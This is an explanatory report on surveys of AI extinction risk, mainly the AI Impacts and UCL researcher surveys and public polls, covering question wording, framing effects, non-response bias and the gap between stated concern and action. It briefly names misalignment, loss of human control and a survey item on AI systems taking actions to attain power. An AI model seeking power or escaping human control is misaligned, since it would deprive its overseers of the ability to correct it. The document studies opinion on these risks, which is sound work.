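# Surveys of Extinction Risk from AI, and Why Stated Concern Has Led to Limited Action

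## How surveys ask about extinction from AI, and what a gap between concern and action means

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Among the possible causes, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, where people use AI to do harm, such as by designing a biological weapon, from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people want. There are no past cases from which to calculate the odds, so most published figures come from asking AI researchers, forecasters and members of the public. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control. In many polls, a majority of the public expresses concern, but spending, votes and laws reflect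 much less of it. Whether this is a contradiction depends on what people meant by their answers.

### Probability, worry, agreement and rank

A survey can measure how likely people think extinction from AI is, how much they worry about it, whether they agree with a statement about it, or how they rank AI against other problems. These measures give very different results, so grouping them all as "concern" is misleading.

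In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked the same 2,407 US adults several kinds of question about AI and adjusted the results to match the national population. It estimated that 59 percent agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15 percent. Yet 68 percent said that in daily life they worried at most a little about the negative effects of AI. Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked a similar sample to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Only 4 percent chose AI, while 42 percent chose nuclear war.

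One person can give all of these answers without contradicting herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 15 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. She agrees with the CAIS statement, which doesn't commit her to doing anything. She worries little from day to day, since extinction seems decades away and she sees nothing she can do about it. She picks nuclear war from the list because she thinks it is somewhat more likely, and at the next election she votes based on housing prices. In the April data, worry was more closely associated with a general expectation that AI would do more harm than good than with a belief in extinction from AI. Rethink Priorities suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may feel they have more control over job loss.

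Even the word "concerned" is ambiguous. The polling company YouGov found 18 percent of Americans very concerned, and 28 percent somewhat concerned, that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents could have been reporting how probable they thought this was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt.

How the public ranks an issue against others matters most for politics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) defines salience as an issue's rank among the problems the public sees as important, and connects it to the weight an issue carries in policymaking. Surveys that offer a list of options can suggest answers that respondents wouldn't have thought of themselves. An open question avoids this problem. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, used an open question about threats to humanity, about 7 percent of US respondents and 11 percent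 of Dutch respondents named AI, according to Rethink Priorities. That question covered only threats to human survival, a much narrower set than the issues voters consider.

### What a probability question has to fix

A percentage means little unless the question defines the event. Extinction is the narrowest outcome. Many surveys add "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in which humanity survives but loses control over its future for good. Existential risk, as Grey and Segerie use the term, covers both, along with outcomes such as a permanent totalitarian regime. They reserve "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. A consistent person would never give a broader outcome a lower probability than a narrower one it includes. People often use the informal term p(doom), meaning someone's probability of an AI-caused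 existential catastrophe, without defining it. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that his team spent about six months on definitions. Earlier statements about "risk from AI" had ranged from people finding AI annoying to everyone dying.

The deadline in the question matters about as much. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 percent of US adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. YouGov set no deadline, and 44 percent of its respondents called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. Without a deadline, respondents could count extinction many centuries away, but the surveys also used different answer scales, so the missing deadline may not explain the whole difference.

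Then there is the condition. Some researchers want the probability of catastrophe outright; others tell respondents to assume that advanced AI will exist. The two are related by a simple product, if one leaves aside extinction caused by weaker systems:

P(extinction by 2100) = P(advanced AI by 2100) × P(extinction by 2100, given advanced AI by then)

A respondent might think that advanced AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone by that date. That respondent should answer 5 percent when asked how likely advanced AI is to kill everyone by 2100, and 10 percent when asked the same question on the assumption that it arrives by then.

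A survey question can also specify what people will do about the danger. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside intervention. A person who expects governments to step in will give a higher estimate of the risk with that instruction than without it. This matters when comparing concern with action, because a forecast made without such an instruction already includes a guess about future action. A low estimate may come from someone who thinks the technology is very dangerous but trusts others to deal with it in time.

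### Median and mean

Suppose five people give probabilities of 0, 1, 5, 20 and 60 percent. The median, the middle answer, is 5 percent. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 17.2 percent. If the highest answer rises from 60 to 90 percent, the mean rises to 23.2 percent and the median stays at 5 percent.

Estimates of extinction risk are usually lopsided, because nobody can answer below zero, most people answer fairly close to it, and a minority give very high figures. In the June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, the most common answer was about 1 percent, the median was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent. A writer can therefore make the public look calm or alarmed by choosing which figure to report. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean is useful for pooling everyone's judgement into a single estimate for a decision, since it gives weight to the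 possibility that the worried minority is right. Neither figure shows how much respondents disagree, which is often the most informative part of the results on this question.

### Who answers, and how the wording moves them

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. If a fifth of a profession is worried about AI, and worried members are twice as likely to reply, a third of the replies will come from worried people. Sending more invitations will not change that share. A low response rate allows for this bias but does not prove that it occurred.

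People can also select themselves into a sample before the survey starts. Kestin and Soares polled the audience of a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, roughly ten times the median among AI researchers. The instruction to assume no intervention and two further years of progress in AI may each have raised the figure, but people who choose to attend a talk with that title are unlikely to be representative of any wider group. Agreement with the CAIS statement, worded identically each time, was 93 percent in this audience, 70 percent among US voters in 2023 and about 40 percent among Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

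A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording, order or format of a question. Karger described one to 80,000 Hours. His team asked several hundred members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. The team then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. When the team later removed the smallest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained.

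Many of these people seem to have had no particular number in mind and to have picked one from the scale they were shown to express "very unlikely." If so, neither 2 percent nor 1 in 30 million is a very reliable measure of public belief. Even people in senior posts may use numbers this way. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented herself as an optimist on the question and gave a figure of about 15 percent. His team had not repeated the experiment with experts, who may have firmer figures in mind. Researchers can partly address the problem by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* did. This shows how much the wording changes the answers, but not which wording comes closest to what people believe.

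Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer says. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024), a critique of survey use in AI research, attributes it to the effort of answering, distraction, or lack of interest in the outcome. It is most likely to affect questions that ask for agreement, since a question that asks for a percentage gives respondents nothing to agree with. If one in ten respondents to the June 2023 poll would have agreed with anything, agreement with the CAIS statement among the rest would still have been 54 percent. If one in five would have, agreement among the rest would have been just under half.

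### The first surveys

Researchers were asking experts such questions by the early 1970s, when the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford for their best guesses about the chances of disasters before 2100. The median estimate for extinction caused by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was 5 percent. The median was also 5 percent for molecular nanotechnology weapons, 4 percent for all wars combined, 2 percent for the worst engineered pandemic and 1 percent for nuclear war. The median for extinction from any cause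 was 19 percent.

For nuclear war, the median probability estimates fell steeply with severity, from 30 percent for at least a million dead to 10 percent for a billion and 1 percent for extinction. For AI, they were 10, 5 and 5 percent. Participants apparently thought that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would probably cause extinction. But Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal, gave no count of respondents, and left out blank answers, although some of them may have meant zero. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe, so their views may not be representative.

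Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four separate groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked respondents to assume that machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would someday exist, and to assign probabilities totaling 100 percent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

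| Group in Müller and Bostrom's poll | Replies | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on human-level AI | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

The overall figure of 18 percent depends a good deal on who replied. Attendees of the conferences on human-level AI gave 72 of the 170 responses and the highest estimate. If each group had equal weight, the figure would be 14 percent. Both groups with high estimates had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether other sceptics had stayed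 away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three of them then did. On the whole, those three did not expect advanced AI to come later than the others did, but three replies are too few to show much, and the comparison covered only when people expected advanced AI, not how dangerous they thought it would be.

People with identical beliefs could have produced both the 5 percent figure in 2008 and the 18 percent figure in 2012–13, so the increase does not show that alarm grew. The 2008 Oxford figure is the median probability given for extinction alone before 2100, without assuming that advanced AI is developed. The later figure is the mean probability given for any existential catastrophe, with no deadline, assuming that advanced AI is developed.

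### Three readings of the gap

Stated concern is what people tell a survey, as distinct from what they do. Judging whether action falls short of that concern requires a standard for action, and a probability alone is not enough to set one. A 5 percent chance of extinction would justify a vast effort if the effort could halve the risk, but no effort if nothing could change it. Proportionate action therefore means the effort that a given probability would justify under a stated method of valuing risk, including an estimate of what the effort would achieve. Where action falls short, there are at least three ways to understand the gap.

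People may be concerned but see no effective way to act. A voter may find no candidate who offers a policy on AI. A researcher may expect a colleague to take over the work if they resign, and a company may expect a rival to carry on if it stops. If this is right, stated concern should stay about the same when survey questions are reworded, and people should act when they are given an easy and effective way to do so.

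People may also be concerned about extinction from AI but rank other things higher. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found some evidence of this even though it asked about agreement, not priorities. Of those who disagreed with the statement, 36 percent mentioned more important priorities, especially climate change. If this explanation is right, people's stated concern is sincere, but they will give up little of what they care about more, and politicians who notice this will not hurry to act. Action should follow if people come to rank AI higher, even if their estimates of the probability of extinction don't change.

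The remaining possibility is that the answers overstate respondents' concern. Some people may agree out of politeness, pick a number because the scale offers it, or give what Rethink Priorities calls a pseudo-opinion, a view with no real attitude behind it. If so, answers should change substantially with the wording of the question, and behaviour should barely change even when acting is easy. The low level of daily worry is consistent with this explanation, but also with the other two.

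People may also understate their fears to avoid seeming unhinged. To test for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents in April 2023 to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The theory was that people are franker about others than about themselves. The median guess was 13 percent, while 9 percent held the view when asked directly. The gap could reflect slight concealment, or people may be bad at guessing what others think.

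## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2024

The best-known figures on what AI researchers think about extinction come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Katja Grace led it each time. Nearly all the questions have stayed the same, so opinion can be tracked over time. Since 2022, the team has also asked randomly chosen groups different versions of its question about extinction. If researchers' stated concern came mainly from the wording, the answers to those versions should differ widely.

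### Whom AI Impacts invited

In 2016 the team invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, to take its survey. Between June and August 2022 it contacted a random half of those who had published at the same conferences in 2021, and 738, or 17 percent, replied.

The October 2023 wave was much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and her colleagues collected about 21,800 names from six conferences and journals and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. To their knowledge, it was the largest survey of AI researchers to date. A preprint appeared in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a fuller version, which also covers the 2022 wave, in October 2025.

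Respondents in 2023 received $50, or an equal donation to charity, for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. The team first tested the payment by offering it to 5 percent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 percent. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to keep people's views about risk from influencing whether they took part.

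AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, that the results were coming soon. The group does not appear to have published them since.

### Four ways of asking about catastrophe

In 2023 AI Impacts asked all respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. It defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

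Later in the questionnaire, each person received one of three questions about extinction at random. The basic version asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would lead to extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic version. None of the three told respondents to assume that advanced AI would be built.

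| Version of the question, 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

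The median answer was at least 5 percent on every version of the question, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version, answered at least 10 percent. Answers to the basic version varied widely. The middle half spanned 19 percentage points, and one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 percent or more.

The answers are not fully consistent. "Extremely bad" covers extinction and, for most people, permanent disempowerment too. The question about it was also conditional on advanced AI arriving. Both should raise the answer, yet the mean was 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the basic version. The format probably explains much of the difference. Someone dividing 100 percent among five outcomes has to take every point given to catastrophe from another outcome, while someone answering a single question about extinction doesn't have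 to think about the alternatives.

The result for loss of control is stranger, because its median was twice as high as the median for AI as a whole. Extinction because humans cannot control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction (somebody could also use it to design a virus), so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. No individual gave contradictory answers here, because each person saw only one version of the question. Chance is not a good explanation either. The 2022 wave produced the same two medians, 5 and 10 percent, and with samples as large as those of 2023, chance alone would produce such a big gap between the means less than 1 percent of the time.

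A fairly small shift in the answers doubled the median. In the basic version, 47 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more, and the median was 5 percent. In the loss-of-control version, 51 percent did, and the median was 10 percent. Probably few respondents chose anything between 5 and 10 percent, because people like round numbers.

A likely reason the answers shifted is that people often judge a specific scenario to be more probable than a general one that includes it, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983. Naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to picture. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans lost control of AI, which could reasonably get a higher answer.

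The 100-year limit lowered the mean only slightly, from 16.2 to 14.4 percent, and did not change the median. Either most of the respondents who fear a catastrophe expect it within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the limit.

These framing effects are small compared with the one Karger's team found among the public. Grace doubts that researchers' 5 percent is a loose way of saying "almost never". She argues that someone who meant one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how the many people who answered 10 or 50 percent could have meant anything but a serious risk.

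Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction. Someone who saw a 1 percent chance of everyone dying and a 4 percent chance of humanity permanently losing control of its future would answer 5 percent. Some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, which she takes as some evidence that extinction is only a small part of the total. The news headlines of January 2024, which reported a 5 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, therefore went further than the survey.

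### Hopes, safety research and the speed of progress

In 2023, 68.3 percent of these researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48 percent still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. These beliefs are compatible, and a researcher who holds both has a reason to make AI safer but may see no reason to stop building it.

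| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers brought forward their forecast for high-level machine intelligence by 13 years. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome nevertheless fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. The mean answer to the basic extinction question hardly changed, from 15.7 percent in 2022 to 16.2 percent in 2023. The larger change came between 2016 and 2022, when the median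 probability of an extremely good outcome halved.

Support for safety research grew over the same years. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise it compared with the present, and 70 percent answered "more" or "much more". The survey defined safety research broadly, as any research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, with examples ranging from making algorithms easier for humans to interpret to studying long-term existential risks. Somebody worried only about unreliable medical software could therefore have given the same answer as somebody worried about extinction. It was also easy to favour more research because the question included no trade-offs.

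Respondents also read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system would do exactly what people told it to do, even where that differed from what they wanted. In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. This gap between concern and action may exist because they thought the problem too hard to make progress on, or thought it could wait until more advanced systems existed.

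Researchers were divided over how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose slower progress, including only 5 percent who chose "much slower", while 27 percent chose the current speed and 38 percent chose faster progress. The question told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so slowing down would not let a rival get ahead. If difficulty coordinating a slowdown had been researchers' only objection to it, many more of them should have chosen slower progress here.

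AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent said the spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73 percent said the same of AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh.

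Of 671 respondents, 55 percent attributed concerns about future risks from AI "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. But 58 percent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, so some respondents probably held both views.

### Leading questions and funding

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him as saying that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Grace replied that researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey. She has since pointed out that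 half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire mentioned extinction even as an example.

The assumption cannot have produced the 5 percent. It applied to the question about long-run outcomes but not to the three extinction questions, where anyone who thought advanced AI impossible could answer zero, and the medians on those questions were as high or higher. Merely asking about extinction may make it seem a serious possibility, and this effect is harder to rule out. Comparing the versions cannot settle the matter because all of them mention extinction. A University College London survey that let researchers name their own worries seems to contradict the AI Impacts results.

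Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The loss-of-control version of the question does name a cause, but a very general one. Another part of the 2023 survey gives his complaint some support. AI Impacts listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". A prominent argument that AI could cause extinction depends on that trait. Many respondents therefore seem to have given a sizeable probability of catastrophe while doubting the best-known account of how it would happen. Still, a person can think each route to disaster unlikely and reach 5 percent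 by adding several together.

Some critics suspect that the survey's funders influenced it. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Grace answers that money for such work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any funder. Much of the survey's funding went to respondents, to make the sample more representative. Her team has also posted the full questions and anonymised answers online for anyone to check. If the funding had an effect, it was probably on the choice of topic, which relates to Dietterich's objection.

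### Who answered

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't respond to emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that other busy people do the same, which would leave a sample of more junior researchers and people "keen to have their voices heard".

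Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as invited authors in general, but those who did respond held much the same views as everyone else. Among them, 59 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Length of career made more difference. The share was 48 percent among respondents with twenty years or more in their field, so a sample with more of them would have shown slightly less concern.

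Her other suspicion, that people with a special interest in the danger were keener to reply, may well be right, as Grace accepts, but the evidence is against it as an explanation of the median. Only 10 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject had a median of 5 percent on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample, while those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal had a median of 9 percent. Without the people with a special interest, the median would still be 5 percent.

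To look for other imbalances, her team used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Industry and academic researchers had the same median on the extinction questions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of each group. People in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average. Respondents with a first degree from Asia had a median of 10 percent on the extinction questions, compared with 5 percent for those from Europe and North America, so more replies from Asia would probably have raised the overall figure.

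Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. No one knows how researchers who publish there would have answered.

Some people stayed away because of their opinions. Like Dietterich, 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. Most may just have been busy, and extinction came up only on the third page. But if all of them had stayed and answered zero, the share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance would have dropped from 58 to 49 percent, and the median would have fallen to just below 5 percent. People who quit later would change the results much less, because 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey.

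The views of the 85 percent of invited researchers who did not reply are by far the largest unknown. Those who did reply may not be typical, even though a response rate of 15 percent is not unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 percent. The University College London survey had a rate of 4 percent.

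It is possible to set a lower limit on concern without knowing what the others think. Suppose that every non-respondent would have answered zero. The share of all invited researchers giving at least 10 percent would then lie between these two figures, depending on the version of the question:

0.15 × 0.38 ≈ 0.06

0.15 × 0.51 ≈ 0.08

Even if every non-respondent would have put the chance of catastrophe below 10 percent, 6 to 8 percent of the invited researchers would still put it at 10 percent or more. On the question about long-run outcomes, more than a thousand people gave such an answer. If every non-respondent would instead have given at least 10 percent, the share would be above 90 percent. These figures show that a substantial number of published AI researchers see a serious risk, but not that the typical one does.

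It would take much less non-response bias to overturn the median. If fewer than about 49 percent of non-respondents would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, then fewer than half of all invited researchers would have done so, and the true median would be below 5 percent. That requires a gap of only nine percentage points between respondents and non-respondents, which is quite possible.

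An earlier survey suggests how much lower the median could be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2019, and that the 524 who responded gave a median probability of 2 percent for an extremely bad outcome. The typical researcher's estimate is probably a few percent, but the surveys cannot provide a much more precise figure.

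### What the forecasts are worth

Researchers may sincerely believe these numbers and still be wrong. Grace and her colleagues acknowledge that experts often forecast badly even in their own field, and their data give reason for doubt. Respondents asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans gave a combined forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others were asked about every *occupation*, which should mean nearly the same thing, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

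The question format also affected the answers. Respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of being feasible put the 50 percent point 17 years away. Those who gave its chance of being feasible by a given year put that point 34 years away. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, gave a median probability of only 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100.

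Grace argues that averages of many rough guesses can be more accurate than the guesses themselves, and that policy has to rest on somebody's guess about the future. She also thinks the survey disproves the common reassurance that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. But she advises treating the numbers as rough estimates and responding to them with more careful analysis. Dietterich doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis and calls for funding to assess each risk and benefit properly.

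People act on their beliefs whether or not those beliefs are accurate, so poor forecasting matters less for comparing concern with action. The beliefs do need to be reasonably firm. Researchers' dates for advanced AI do not look firm, since a small change of wording moved the combined forecast by 69 years. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe varied less, with medians of 5 or 10 percent on every version of the question. This counts against the idea that the wording created their concern, although a stable estimate can still have little influence on what a person does.

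### What has changed since 2023

The latest published figures in the series describe opinion in October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Respondents at that time gave AI an even chance of being able, by about 2042, to carry out a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference without human help. By July 2026, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, had already warned that results only a few years old might no longer hold.

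*Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. Only people who agree with a petition sign it, so the signatures do not show how common this view is among researchers.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) provides better evidence of a shift. It reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, only 35 percent of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. Opinion may have moved a long way in three years, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. AI Impacts asked which speed would make respondents most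 optimistic and gave them no option to stop, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers.

There is less evidence about the probability of catastrophe itself. Kestin and Soares got a mean of 50.5 percent with an adapted version of the basic extinction question, but they asked a self-selected Harvard audience, not researchers. Researchers could have come to favour a slowdown without raising their risk estimates, for example because they now expect advanced AI much sooner and want more time to prepare.

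## The University College London survey of what worries AI researchers

In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The question was open and, unlike AI Impacts' survey, did not mention extinction. Only about 3 percent of those who answered mentioned existential risk. The first results appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues then analysed the written answers in detail in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They present the 3 percent as a corrective to public debate, which they think pays too much attention to extinction. The figure is not directly comparable with AI Impacts' median of 5 percent because the two questions measure different things.

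### Whom the team asked

No ready-made list of AI researchers existed, so the team built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. It collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 under four headings: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment. Over about a month, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people who finished the survey and had ticked a consent box.

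Respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, 11 percent in the UK and 8 percent in China. Seventy-seven percent worked in universities or research organisations. AI Impacts contacted only authors from six leading conferences and journals, whereas the UCL list also included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Still, three quarters of the UCL respondents said their job mostly involved AI.

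### What researchers wrote

The open question received 3,718 answers. The team tried sorting them with topic-modelling software, found the results unhelpful, and sorted them by hand instead. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team reduced these to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

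| Worry (selected categories) | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

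Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 mentions. No worry came close to dominating, and even malicious use appeared in only about one answer in nine. Many answers fell into more than one category, so the shares add up to about 137 percent, and some of the roughly 126 people may have mentioned existential risk alongside another worry.

The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, "advanced AI" (2.0 percent) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) are separate categories, but all of them cover fears about advanced AI, and there may be others. Together these five would make up 12 percent of answers, more than malicious use, if no answer fell into more than one of them, but only 4 percent if they overlapped as much as possible. Not everyone in these categories was thinking of a catastrophe. Other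 categories can be merged too, and nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use.

Karanam notes that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case. One respondent who feared what criminals, armies and companies would do with AI dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence. Another wrote only that AI was a powerful tool that could end up "in the wrong hands", which could refer to anything from faked photographs to an engineered virus. Some answers about malicious use may therefore have been about people using AI to cause extinction.

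Respondents' main worries varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable. Fifty-one percent agreed that it is, and 24 percent disagreed. Of those who agreed, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were five times as likely to name hype as their main worry.

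Yet respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Among all respondents, 29 percent wanted this and about four in ten did not, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Expecting very powerful AI evidently makes some researchers more fearful and others more eager, so support for caution would not necessarily grow if more researchers came to expect it.

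### Comparison with the UK public

The team took some of its questions from surveys of the UK public, including one by the Office for National Statistics in 2023. Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril* reports some of the public's answers, and O'Donovan and colleagues report others.

| | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 54% | 13% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
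| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |
| Concerned about misinformation | 77% | 68% |
| Concerned about use of personal data without consent | 65% | 71% |

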